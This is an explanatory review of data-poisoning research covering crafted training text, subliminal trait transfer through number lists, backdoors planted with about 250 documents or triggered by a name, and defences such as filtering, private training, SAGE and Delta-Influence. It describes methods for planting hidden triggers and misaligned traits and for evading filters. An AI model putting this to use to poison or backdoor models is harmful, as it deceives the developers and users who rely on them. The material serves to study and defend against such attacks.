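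This study replaced whole answers, so its results may not hold for slight changes to images. But a clean-label perturbation is even less likely to resemble the natural cause of a behaviour. A clean model might mistake a car for a ship because its training images include many ships and few cars against water. An attacker can produce the same mistake with faint patterns spread over 100 pictures that contain no water. Rosser and colleagues altered stories to make "cat" more likely in place of "bee". In one story, the optimisation removed the word "cat" and inserted "bee" and "hive", so someone looking for natural causes of a preference for "cat" would be unlikely to start with that story.

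To explain a behaviour that arose without an attacker, researchers have to change the original training data and show that the behaviour changes as predicted. Koh and Liang could have tested their explanation of the hospital classifier by putting the 20 deleted children's records back. Similarly, researchers who poison a model know which examples they altered, so they can check whether an attribution method finds them. A defender could also use such a method to trace a wrong prediction back to the poisons behind it.

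## Can training text be crafted to control a language model?

An attacker can change a pixel value from 200 to 201 without anyone noticing, but can't change the word "cat" by a similarly small amount. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and a small gradient step almost always ends between tokens. Rosser and colleagues suspected that the restriction to whole tokens was one reason their attack on a language model rarely changed the model's first choice.

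The definition of a clean-label attack doesn't carry over exactly to language models. Text has no equivalent of the perturbation bound, because replacing one word ("now" with "not") can reverse a sentence's meaning. It also has no separate label to check, because a language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so the text itself supplies the correct answers. Researchers therefore use a looser condition, that the training text should look ordinary for its kind and should not state or show the behaviour it induces. They may enforce this with a filter, such as one that keeps only answers made up entirely of numbers.

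### Training a model to write the data

In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) train a language model, the generator, to write new text rather than adjust existing text. The generator paraphrases Wikipedia articles, and a second model, the learner, then trains on the paraphrases. The aim is to raise $\Phi$, which can be any measure of the trained learner that is differentiable with respect to the learner's parameters.

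The generator improves by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with high rewards more probable. Using $\Phi$ itself as the reward, measured after the learner has trained on a whole dataset, gives one number for thousands of texts and doesn't show which of them helped. Thrush and colleagues estimate that this approach could take thousands of times as much compute as ordinary reinforcement learning.

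Their method, called Dataset Policy Gradient, gives each text its own reward. It multiplies the training loss of text $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$. All the weights equal 1, so they don't affect training, but the derivative of $\Phi$ with respect to each weight measures how much that text contributed:

$$r(x_i) = \frac{\partial}{\partial w_i} \Phi\big(\mathcal{A}(w, D)\big)\Big|_{w=1}$$

Here $\mathcal{A}(w, D)$ is the learner after training on the dataset $D$ with weights $w$. The derivative is a metagradient, computed through the training steps using Engstrom and colleagues' method.

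For example, suppose the learner has a single parameter that starts at 0, and $\Phi$ is its value after one training step with a learning rate of 0.1. If the losses of two texts have gradients of −3 and 1, the step moves the parameter to $0.3w_1 - 0.1w_2$, which is 0.2 when both weights are 1. Using $\Phi$ as the reward would give both texts a reward of 0.2. Using the metagradient instead gives the first text 0.3 and the second −0.1, so the generator learns to write more texts like the first.

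Each round of the method has three steps:

1. The generator writes four paraphrases of each article in a batch.
2. A fresh copy of the learner trains on all the paraphrases, and the metagradient gives each one a reward.
3. The generator's parameters change so that it becomes more likely to write the paraphrases that scored above the others for the same article.

### Does the reward point the right way?

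Ideally, the generator would follow the gradient of $F$, the average value of $\Phi$ over all the datasets it might write. The method instead uses the gradient of a substitute, $F'$, which keeps the texts already written and changes their weights as the generator's probabilities change. If a text becomes 1.2 times as probable, its weight in the learner's training rises to 1.2.

Reweighting and rewriting have the same effect on the learner's average gradient. Suppose two texts with gradients 1 and −1 are equally probable, and the generator raises the probability of the first to 0.6. New samples would have an average gradient of 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2. The old samples, with weights of 1.2 and 0.8, also average 0.2. But the average squared gradient is 1 for new samples and 1.04 for reweighted ones, so the two training runs have slightly different amounts of random noise. Thrush and colleagues bound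 the resulting error:

$$\|\nabla F - \nabla F'\| = O\big(\eta^{1/4} B^{-1/2} + \sqrt{\eta T}\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the learner's learning rate, $B$ its batch size and $T$ the number of training steps. The error is small if the batches are large and the learner takes few, short steps.

The proof assumes that the learner trains with SGD and has a convex loss, meaning a loss that never curves downwards. Language models don't have convex losses, and the experiments worked well only when the learner used Adam instead of SGD. The theorem therefore suggests the method should work in simple cases, but it doesn't cover the experiments.

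The need for Adam may come from how it sets the size of each step. Adam divides a parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, so its first step moves most parameters by about the same distance, in a direction that depends only on the gradient's sign. If a text contributes 1 to a parameter's total gradient of 10, it hardly affects that parameter's step, but if the total is 0.5, the same contribution reverses the step's direction. For a single SGD step, the reward becomes an inner product of gradients, which doesn't distinguish between these cases. Thrush and colleagues report only that Adam adds terms to the metagradient, so this explanation is a guess.

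### A QR code in the weights

In the first experiment, Thrush and colleagues tried to draw a QR code in the weights of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They chose a patch of 21 by 21 weights in its output layer and assigned each weight a black or white square. The colour of a square in the resulting code depended on whether its weight rose or fell during training. In each of 200 rounds, the generator wrote 98,304 paraphrases and GPT-2 trained on them for 96 steps. Training on the final set produced a code that a phone could scan.

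The pattern is faint because 96 Adam steps at a learning rate of 0.000005 can move a weight by at most about 0.0005. Only the direction of the change matters. Thrush and colleagues ran the experiment once and did not test the generator on articles outside its training data.

They also tried the method on a smaller picture, the number 67 in a patch of 6 by 7 weights, and tested it on new articles. They computed the rewards through 1, 8 or 96 training steps, using the same total number of paraphrases, and always tested the result with 96 steps. Only Adam with 96 steps got all 42 weights right, on the second attempt, with a different sample of articles. The sample paraphrases from this generator are mostly coherent, if clumsy, accounts of a rally driver's career, and nothing in them refers to the number 67.

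When the aim was to shrink the Euclidean norm of the whole output layer, the norm fell slightly, but by the end the generator was producing strings of unrelated words. Its reward depended only on the learner, with no penalty for departing from ordinary text. An attacker who wanted inconspicuous text would have to add such a penalty, and Thrush and colleagues did not test how much control the attacker would then have.

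### Spanish without being asked

The remaining experiments used the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 as the learner and based the rewards on a single training step. They measured how well the learner predicted a set of short passages in German, Spanish, French or Italian. The articles were in English and the prompt did not mention translation, but with the Adam optimizer, the generator learned to write in the language of the passages all four times. In the Spanish case, it seems to have picked up the style of the passages, which come from stories, before it switched languages. Simpler rewards, such as similarity to the passages or the output of a language detector, rarely worked, and when they did, the generator soon repeated a few words endlessly.

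The researchers then trained Llama on 10 million tokens from each generator. The table gives the perplexity on held-out passages, where a lower value means the model predicts the text better.

| Training data | German | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 133.9 | 204.3 | 89.2 | 129.3 |
| Untrained generator | 141.0 | 218.4 | 97.3 | 145.0 |
| Generator trained with SGD rewards | 98.7 | 53.6 | 47.8 | 86.9 |
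| Generator trained with Adam rewards | 64.0 | 31.1 | 33.1 | 43.1 |
| The original kind of passages | 43.8 | 17.9 | 21.9 | 29.9 |

The SGD row is surprising because its paraphrases were not in the right language, yet they made the learner much better at predicting that language. This result also conflicts with the statement in the paper's introduction that data from SGD rewards did not make the learner do well, even when the learner later trained with Adam. The reason for the improvement is unclear, but this row comes closer than the Adam row to being an example of text that induces an ability without showing it.

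The last experiment rewarded the generator according to how well the learner predicted one random 32-character identifier. The identifier never appeared in the generator's early outputs, but after 360 rounds the generator had learned to write it, followed by unrelated algebra problems. The rewards therefore contain enough information to specify an arbitrary string, but anyone reading the data would see the string.

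Thrush and colleagues warn that adversaries could use the method for subtle poisoning, although they did not attempt such an attack. The generator wrote all or nearly all of the learner's training text, whereas the image attacks usually altered less than 1% of the data. They also trained the generator using a copy of the learner with the same starting weights. The language data also worked on a related version of Llama, lowering its Spanish perplexity from 163.0 to 20.2, but the researchers did not test a learner from another model family.

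### Inputs that are not text

Another way around the problem of discrete words is to optimise embeddings, the vectors of numbers that represent tokens inside a model. Embeddings can change by small amounts, and the optimised ones don't have to match any real word. Rosser and colleagues perturbed embeddings in their cipher experiment. *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses them to make useful training data.

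One method starts from ordinary web text and computes the parameter update that training on its embeddings would cause. It then estimates, to first order, how that update would change the loss on a set of reference texts, and adjusts the embeddings so that the update would lower this loss further. Like gradient matching, this optimizes the inputs for the update they cause, but the objective does not keep the embeddings close to those of real words.

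Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned six models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on 50, 100 or 200 such sequences. The sequences beat an earlier gradient-matching method in 31 of 36 comparisons when 50 were used, and in 35 of 36 at both larger sizes. The gains were small. With 50 sequences, the smallest model's score on a mathematics test rose from 32.7% to 34.2%, compared with 33.0% after training on the original text.

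The experiment is weak evidence that unreadable data can replace ordinary data, since the original text hardly helped either. The model still had to predict the original, readable tokens, so only its inputs were unreadable. The method has limited use for an attacker, because a web page contains words and cannot deliver embeddings to someone else's training run.

### Numbers from a model that loves owls

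In subliminal learning, ordinary-looking data affect a model's behaviour although nobody has optimised them to do so. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) give a "teacher" model a trait, for example with a system prompt saying that it loves owls. The teacher then continues lists of random numbers. The researchers discard any answer that is not a plain list of numbers and fine-tune a "student", usually a copy of the original model, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names the owl more often than it did before fine-tuning. Lists from a teacher that gives harmful answers can also make the student misaligned.

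The teacher generates these lists in the normal way, and its trait slightly shifts the probabilities of the numbers it produces. Nobody computes which numbers would teach the student to prefer owls, so the lists are not perturbed data in the sense of the image attacks. An attacker could exploit the shift by choosing the teacher, but would have no direct control over individual examples.

Cloud, Le and colleagues' 2025 summary, *Subliminal Learning*, reports that the effect occurs only when the teacher and student share the same base model. Later work suggests that this requirement is not absolute. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found much weaker transfer between different models than within one, and cites a study that found transfer between model families in records of AI agents' actions. The traits in the original study were also simple, and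 Nature Asia reports that the researchers call for further research on how students could acquire more complex ones.

### One step towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also prove that a single, small enough step of gradient descent on any output of the teacher moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, whatever the data are about (as restated by Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026, in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*).

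A simple case shows why. Let the student have parameters $\theta_0$ and the teacher $\theta_0 + \delta$, where the small change $\delta$ gives the teacher its trait. For an input $x$, let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its parameters. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\delta$. If the student trains to copy the teacher under a squared-error loss, one step of size $\alpha$ changes its parameters by $\alpha J^\top J \delta$. The inner product of this step with $\delta$ is

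$$\delta^\top \big(\alpha J^\top J \delta\big) = \alpha \|J\delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

so the student moves partly in the teacher's direction unless the trait has no effect on the output for $x$.

Most of the step can still be in directions unrelated to the trait. Suppose the model computes $\theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$ and the trait is a change of 1 in $\theta_1$. For the input $(0.1, 1)$, the step is $\alpha(0.01, 0.1)$, which changes $\theta_2$ ten times as much as $\theta_1$. For the input $(0.1, -1)$, the step is $\alpha(0.01, -0.1)$. Over the two steps, the changes to $\theta_2$ cancel, while the changes to $\theta_1$ add up and move the model towards the teacher. This is one way in which thousands of meaningless lists could teach a model a preference.

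The argument requires the student and teacher to start from the same parameters. If they don't, their outputs differ for many reasons unrelated to the trait, and copying the teacher's outputs may not move the student along $\delta$. The theorem also covers only one small step and doesn't predict how strongly the student will show the trait. It doesn't apply directly to a teacher whose trait comes from a system prompt, because that teacher has the same parameters as the student.

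### What carries the trait?

Researchers have proposed several explanations since. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) describes one from Schrodi and colleagues, in which most numbers in a list would be the same whatever the teacher's trait. At a few positions, several numbers are about equally likely, and the trait determines which one appears. Ignoring the numbers at these positions, called "divergence tokens", during training largely prevents the student from acquiring the trait. An earlier explanation was that the output layer links certain numbers to certain animals, but Schrodi and colleagues found that transfer doesn't require such links.

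Morgulis and Hewitt studied what changes inside the student. They gave the teacher its trait with a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to its internal activations. After fine-tuning on the teacher's lists, the student's activations had shifted in the direction of that vector, mainly in the layers where the teacher had received it. Training a new vector on the lists alone produced one similar to the original. They optimised the steering vector but still did not optimise the lists.

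Researchers disagree about whether this also describes teachers with a system prompt. Morgulis and Hewitt cite Blank and colleagues, who argue that the prompt acts like a single steering vector, which fine-tuning then installs in the student. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found the shift in students of steered teachers but not in students of prompted ones, and they failed to train a steering vector on the prompted teachers' lists. They used different models from Morgulis and Hewitt, which might explain some of the disagreement.

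Hadley and Gultepe also asked why the numbers a model writes should be linked to its preference for an animal. The link may be one of meaning. For example, a model that prefers cats might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. Alternatively, the link may be an accident of the model's weights. They added random noise to the weights and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student, reasoning that noise would weaken meaningful links and create more accidental ones. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. This supports the accidental explanation and would explain why the models have to be related, since only a close copy shares the same accidents. However, the noise may also have made the students easier to change in general.

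To study how the signal builds up, Liu and colleagues compare each list's log-probability under the owl prompt with its average log-probability under neutral prompts. A list that is 1.2 times as likely under the owl prompt has a gap of ln 1.2, or 0.18. The gap can be negative for a single list, but not on average over the teacher's output. For single examples, the gap correlated only weakly (0.05 to 0.27) with how far one training step moved the student along the trait's direction. Over 200 steps, the correlations were between 0.77 and 0.85.

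The second set of correlations compares ten groups of examples. Averaging within groups removes much of the noise, so the higher figures do not by themselves show that small effects accumulate. An intervention gives better evidence. When Liu and colleagues penalised movement along the trait's direction during training, the share of malicious answers fell from 29.55% to 6.45%.

Researchers also disagree about how the student must be trained. Most experiments use LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains small additional matrices. According to Morgulis and Hewitt, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the effect vanishes when all weights are trained. Using steered teachers, Morgulis and Hewitt found transfer without LoRA and also with plain SGD, which Blank and colleagues had found ineffective. They cite another study that found transfer at every size of LoRA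 matrix once the other settings were tuned. The claim that the effect requires LoRA is therefore probably wrong, though the effect seems sensitive to training settings.

### About 250 documents

An attacker who doesn't need to hide the behaviour can write documents that demonstrate it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) inserted malicious documents into the training data of language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The number of documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly constant across these sizes, at about 250.

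A fixed number of poisoned documents makes up a share of the largest dataset about 43 times smaller than its share of the smallest. A budget stated as a percentage would therefore make the attack on a large model look much harder than it is. Schwarzschild and colleagues had raised a similar objection for image classifiers.

These documents contain the behaviour they teach, so a reviewer who read one could recognise it. This makes each one easier to detect than the data in subliminal learning, but the attacker needs very few of them and no related teacher model.

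### Can clean data make poison stronger?

Souly and colleagues found that adding clean data made little difference, but other studies found that it weakened the poison. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites Schrodi and colleagues, who nearly eliminated subliminal learning by taking a quarter of the lists from a teacher without the trait. It also cites Rando and Tramèr, who could not plant a universal backdoor when less than about 5% of the human-preference training data was poisoned.

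Clarke and colleagues found that adding ordinary data to crafted data can make the crafted data effective. They instructed a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists never answered in German. After they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for users with other names or none, the student answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

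The additional training time did not cause the effect. Training on only the 5,000 poisoned lists for the same number of steps still produced no German, and training on twenty times as many poisoned lists without clean ones produced at most 4% German. In a training set of 30,000 lists, the effect was strongest when 30% were poisoned and disappeared when all were.

The researchers found the same pattern in three settings without a teacher. The table shows how often each model displayed the trait when the trigger was present.

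| Poisoned data | Trigger | Trait | Poison alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | "Michael" | answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Obsolete bird names | "Michael" | writes as if in the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that game a test | a system prompt asking for this | gives misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Digits mislabelled as 7 | white patch in a corner | classifies other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

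The last row is for a small image classifier. The researchers poisoned its training data with patched images of the digits 0 to 4, then tested it on patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, which they had never poisoned.

Their explanation resembles the one for why networks ignore triggers in correctly labelled images. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the task of continuing numbers always occur together, so either could account for the trait. Training links the trait to the task, the more prominent of the two, so the student doesn't show it in ordinary conversation. Adding clean lists, which contain the task without the trait, makes the name the better explanation. Turner and colleagues had solved the same problem for images by weakening the natural features instead of adding clean data.

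A small regression model makes this precise. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the student shows a fraction

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

of the trait when the trigger is present. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, and $q$ is the similarity of the clean task to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. Clarke and colleagues use $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$ as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, $L$ is 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task ($q = 1$) raises it to 0.76. With only 500 poisoned examples, $L$ can never exceed 0.25, however much clean data there is.

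The model may also reconcile the conflicting results. Clean data strengthen a poison if they rule out a rival explanation for the trait, which they can do only if the poisoned examples contain a trigger that the clean ones lack. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from their lists, the students never answered in German. Without a trigger, clean lists only contradict the poisoned ones, which may be what happened in Schrodi and colleagues' experiment. Unrelated clean data strengthened the poison less or not at all. Replacing the clean number lists with general instructions brought the rate of German answers back to 0%.

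So far, the evidence for strengthening comes from fine-tuning two small language models and one simple image classifier. Even in these experiments, it was not universal. Gemma learned the German trait from 50,000 or more poisoned lists without any clean data, which the regression model cannot explain. Adding very large amounts of clean data weakened the effect again once a training batch contained less than one poisoned example on average. Nobody has yet tested whether strengthening occurs when a large model trains from scratch, the setting closest to that of Souly and colleagues.

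### Finding the responsible examples

Clarke and colleagues cite evidence that filtering text by its content does not reliably stop subliminal transfer. Attribution methods estimate an example's effect on the model instead of relying on its meaning, so they might work even when a reader finds nothing suspicious in the text. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested three of these methods on number lists, using three models and three animals for each. One was EK-FAC, the approximation to influence functions that Rosser and colleagues used. The other two compared gradients without correcting for curvature.

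They ranked the data by estimated influence on the animal preference and trained new students on different parts of the ranking. For Qwen2.5-3B and dogs, the top 30% of the lists had as much effect as the full dataset, and so did the top 10% of individual tokens. For the same model and elephants, the ranking was much less effective at separating influential data from the rest.

To compare the cases, the researchers took the difference in preference between students trained on the top and bottom tenths of the ranking and divided it by the full effect of fine-tuning. A score of 1 means that the two groups differ as much as fully fine-tuned students differ from the original model, and a score of 0 means that they don't differ. For single tokens, EK-FAC scored between 0.25 and 1.30. For whole lists, its score was indistinguishable from zero in three of the nine cases. The simpler methods had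 no significant effect in more than a third of the settings.

When the researchers filtered single tokens, targeting divergence tokens usually worked better than using any attribution method. Finding divergence tokens requires other versions of the teacher with different traits, which a developer who receives a suspicious dataset is unlikely to have. The attribution methods also required extra information, since Weckbecker and colleagues computed the scores on a model that already had the preference, using questions about the animal it preferred.

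## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

A victim can clean the data before training, train in a way that weakens the poisons, or repair the model after it makes a suspicious mistake. Each option discards images, lowers accuracy or adds computing time, and must still work once attackers know about it. Random crops and flips, for example, weakened the gradient-matching attack until Geiping and colleagues applied the same transformations while computing the poisons.

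### Filtering the training set

Human inspection catches few clean-label poisons. *SAGE* cites a study by Zeng and colleagues in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks. The annotators missed more than 86% of the correctly labelled poisons, which is close to guessing.

*Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) proposed comparing each training image with its neighbours in feature space. The filter finds the $k$ training images with the most similar features and takes their most common label. If the image's own label is different, the victim leaves the image out of training.

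The filter works against feature collision because a successful collision puts the poison among images with another label. In the two-pixel example, the poison's feature is 0.99. The nearest clean image with the same label is at 0, and the nearest image of the target's class is closer, at 1.5, so the filter removes the poison with $k = 1$.

The filter needs a larger $k$ when there are more poisons. If 50 poisons collide with the same target, they are also each other's neighbours, so each has 49 neighbours with its own label. Even if all its other neighbours belong to the target's class, $k$ must be at least 99 for them to outvote those 49.

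Gradient matching doesn't require the poisons' features to be close to the target's, and Geiping and colleagues found that their poisons were distributed in feature space much like clean images. They tested an outlier filter, which the attack was not optimised to evade, on six CIFAR-10 datasets with 2,000 poisons each. Removing 500 images caught 248 poisons on average, compared with 200 for a random choice, and removing 1,000 caught 467, compared with 400. More than 1,500 poisons remained after the larger removal, three times the number in their main experiments.

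A filter that examines something other than features may still detect the poisons. *Delta-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested a detector that measures how quickly pixel values vary across an image. Natural photographs consist mostly of gradual changes, while crafted perturbations often add rapid ones. The detector found 93.6% of the gradient-matching poisons in CIFAR-10, but only about one in ten of the images it flagged was a poison, so using it would mean discarding some 4,600 images, or 9% of the dataset. It found only 3.2% of the poisons from an attack with a smoother pattern. An attacker who knows about the detector could therefore probably evade it by avoiding rapid changes, though this might weaken the attack.

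### Limiting what each image can teach

Differentially private training limits the effect of each training example. Before each parameter update, it shortens any example's gradient that is longer than a set limit, a step called clipping, and adds random noise to the sum of the gradients. Privacy researchers developed the method to prevent anyone from working out whether a particular person's data were in the training set.

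In its simplest form, the guarantee is that changing one training example multiplies the probability of any training outcome by at most $e^s$, where a smaller $s$ requires more noise. Changing $m$ examples can multiply it by up to $e^{ms}$. With $s = 0.01$, one poison can multiply the probability of the attacker's outcome by at most about 1.01, but 500 poisons can multiply it by up to $e^5$, or about 148, so the guarantee then gives little protection.

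The method can still help in practice. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) found that it forced an attacker using several clean-label poisons to add more of them. It was relatively ineffective against a strong attack designed to reduce overall accuracy, although they considered that attack unrealistic.

Geiping and colleagues tested noise and clipping during training as a defence against gradient matching. Reducing the attack's success rate to less than 15% required enough noise to lower the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 percentage points. The defence was considerably less effective against an attacker who knew the noise level and added the same kind of noise and clipping while computing the poisons.

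However, the experiment clipped the gradient of each mini-batch as a whole to save computation, which doesn't limit the influence of individual images. Suppose a poison contributes a gradient of length 9 and a clean image contributes one of length 1. Clipping each to a length of 1 makes them equally strong, but clipping their sum shrinks both by the same factor, so the poison stays nine times as strong. The experiment therefore measures the effect of noise and is only weak evidence about full differentially private training.

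Strong data augmentation is a less demanding defence. Mixup blends two training images and their labels, while CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and adjusts the label to match. If mixup averages a poison with a clean image, a perturbation of 8 shrinks to 4, and the label becomes half one class and half another. The poison's contribution to the gradient is also hard for the attacker to control, because it varies with the image the poison is mixed with.

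Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, report that strong data augmentation greatly reduces the threat without lowering accuracy. In their trigger experiments, CutMix raised validation accuracy by 9%. They also found that the defence remained effective against attackers who adapted to it. Gradient matching achieved its success rates of about 90% against victim models trained with only crops and flips, so a developer who already uses CutMix may be harder to attack than those figures suggest.

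Adversarial training is another defence. When Shafahi and colleagues trained all of a network's layers on data containing a single poisoned frog image, the network learned to tell that image from the target. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, a 2021 paper, builds on this by having the victim make poisons during training and train on them, so that the network learns to resist such perturbations. Making the poisons takes extra computation, unlike mixing images.

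A fourth method, EPIC, drops suspicious images during training. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, found that the gradients of effective poisons move away from those of their own class and towards the target's. They also become very different from one another within a few epochs, before the model misclassifies the target. EPIC therefore drops images whose gradients have few close neighbours. Dropping the images with the highest loss or lowest confidence worked less well, because it removed more clean images and left effective poisons in place. This makes sense for clean-label attacks, since the poisons are correctly labelled and often easy for the network to classify.

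### Starting from two known poisons

These filters look for images that seem unusual, without any known examples of poisons from the dataset. *SAGE* (2026) assumes that an expert has already identified a few poisons. In its standard setting for CIFAR-10, the victim has 22 verified images, two clean ones from each class and two poisons.

The method first trains a network on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, to give images of the same class similar features. It then compares every unverified image $i$ with the verified ones and estimates the probability that it is a poison:

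$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{\sum_{j} \exp(\tau\, s_{ij})\, g_j}{\sum_{j} \exp(\tau\, s_{ij})}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the features of image $i$ and verified image $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 if image $j$ is a poison and 0 if it is clean. The scale $\tau$ determines how strongly the estimate favours the most similar images. The victim removes every image with an estimate of 0.5 or more.

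For example, suppose an image is equally similar to all 20 clean examples. The two poisons outweigh them only if each has more than ten times the weight of a clean example. With $\tau = 13$, the image must be about 0.18 more similar to the poisons than to the clean examples, since $\exp(13 \times 0.18)$ is about 10. The paper also reports a scale of 3.5 for what seems to be the same design, which would require a difference of about 0.65.

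The method can pick out poisons without removing the attacker's whole class, even though the verified poisons all come from that class. On CIFAR-10, it found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average while removing 769 to 995 images in total, far fewer than the 5,000 in the attacker's class. When the clean examples were not spread evenly over the classes, the method removed about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of 180 to 220, probably because any clean frog looks more like a poisoned frog than like a clean lorry.

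The paper also tests earlier defences. The table shows their results against gradient matching with a bound of 16 on CIFAR-10, averaged over 20 poisoned datasets. Meta-Sift ranks images by how likely they are to be clean, and in these tests it discards the 1,000 lowest-ranked.

| Defence | Images removed | Poisons removed, of 500 | Attack success | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95% | 94.9% |
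| Deep k-NN | 225 | 39 | 10% | 90.1% |
| Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 51 | 40% | 89.5% |
| EPIC | 20,174 | 60 | 5% | 87.9% |
| SAGE | 897 | 480 | 5% | 89.9% |

Deep k-NN removed less than half a percent of the images, which should hardly have affected accuracy, but accuracy fell by almost five points. The defended networks probably differed from the undefended ones in some other part of their training, which may also have made them harder to poison. Comparing the defences with each other is therefore more reliable than comparing them with no defence.

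Deep k-NN and EPIC stopped most attacks even though they left about nine in ten poisons in the data. EPIC removed 40% of the dataset but only 12% of the poisons. Removing as many images at random would have caught about 200 poisons, far more than EPIC did. A difference in training can't fully explain these results, because with a bound of 22, the attack succeeded in 60% of trials after Meta-Sift removed 59 poisons but in only 5% after Deep k-NN removed 56. Perhaps a few poisons cause most of the attack's effect, and the more successful filters happen to remove them.

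Removing some of the poisons at random is usually not enough to stop an attack. Geiping and colleagues deleted half of a poisoned ImageNet training set at random, and the attack still succeeded in all five runs. After they deleted 70%, it succeeded in three of five.

The filters did better against attacks on a frozen network. With a bound of 8 and no defence, Bullseye succeeded in every trial. Its success rate fell to 20% with Deep k-NN, 10% with EPIC and zero with SAGE. EPIC removed about 9,200 images in this case, including most of the poisons. Feature collision was not a demanding test, since it succeeded in only 15–35% of trials without a defence.

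On Tiny ImageNet, SAGE found only 126 of 250 Bullseye poisons and reduced the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%. That is a fall from six successes to two in 20 trials, which could easily be chance. EPIC discarded 40% of the dataset and lowered accuracy from 61.5% to 55.7%, but the attack's success rate stayed at 30%.

Trigger attacks were harder to stop. SAGE reduced the success rates of four clean-label trigger attacks from around 90% to between 13% and 46%, and lowered accuracy by at most 2.4 points. Another filter, FLARE, reduced all four success rates to about 10% or less, but it removed so many useful images that accuracy fell to between 46% and 55%.

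SAGE needs little computation. Training its feature network takes about 30 minutes, and checking 50,000 images takes four minutes. The hard part is finding the first two poisons, because professional annotators miss many of them. The paper discusses attackers who know about SAGE but doesn't test the defence against them. It suggests that they could make the poisons less similar to one another, which might weaken the attack but would undermine SAGE's central assumption. Its re-tests of earlier defences also used only standard attacks, not ones adapted to the defence in use.

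### Tracing one wrong answer back to the data

In a targeted attack, the victim may notice nothing until the model misclassifies the target. Li and colleagues start from that mistake, look for the training images that caused it, and retrain without them. The obvious approach is to score each training image by its influence on the wrong answer and remove the highest-scoring images.

Flagging images by their estimated influence failed against gradient matching on CIFAR-10. EK-FAC, the approximation that Rosser and colleagues used in their attack, found 17.4% of the poisons, and only 0.8% of the images it flagged were poisons. Poisons made up 1% of the dataset, so picking images at random would have been slightly more precise. TRAK, another method for estimating influence, did no better than chance. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* had already warned that influence functions describe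 modern deep networks poorly because the networks' loss surfaces are so irregular.

Scores can also be high for ordinary reasons. If the model takes an aeroplane for a frog, many clean frogs support that answer simply by teaching the model what frogs look like. Delta-Influence tries to separate this general support from the effect of the poisons by changing the misclassified test image and computing the scores again:

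1. Compute the influence of every training image on the model's wrong answer for the test image.
2. Blur, rotate or recolour the test image, pair it with a random label, and recompute all the scores.
3. Repeat the second step with other transformations, and record how much each training image's score changes each time.
4. Flag the training images whose scores fall sharply under nearly all the transformations.

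For example, suppose a clean frog image scores 5 and a poisoned one scores 6, which is too close for a threshold to separate them reliably. If a transformation leaves the clean image's score at 5 but lowers the poisoned image's score to 1, the changes of 0 and −5 distinguish them. Clean images sometimes show a large drop too, but rarely under every transformation, so the method uses several.

Changing the label contributed most to finding poisons, while changing the image reduced false alarms. Li and colleagues' printed formula would give negative scores to images that support the wrong answer, so its sign must be reversed for the scores to match their description.

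The method was tested against gradient matching and two trigger attacks that use wrong labels, on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. After the networks were retrained without the flagged images, the attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time in all six cases. The best of the five other detection methods achieved this in three cases.

For gradient matching on CIFAR-10, the method flagged only 97 of the 500 poisons (19.4%). Removing the flagged images reduced the attack's success to 0%, and accuracy was 91.0%. When the researchers instead removed the 403 poisons the method missed, the attack still succeeded every time. They conclude that the 97 poisons account for nearly all the effect. This would help explain why Deep k-NN and EPIC can stop an attack while missing most of the poisons.

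The comparison is imperfect because only 3.3% of the flagged images were poisons. The victim therefore discarded about 2,800 clean images along with the 97 poisons, whereas the second test removed no clean images. Some of the discarded clean images may also have contributed to the wrong answer, for example because they resembled the target. Removing only the 97 poisons would have shown whether they were responsible.

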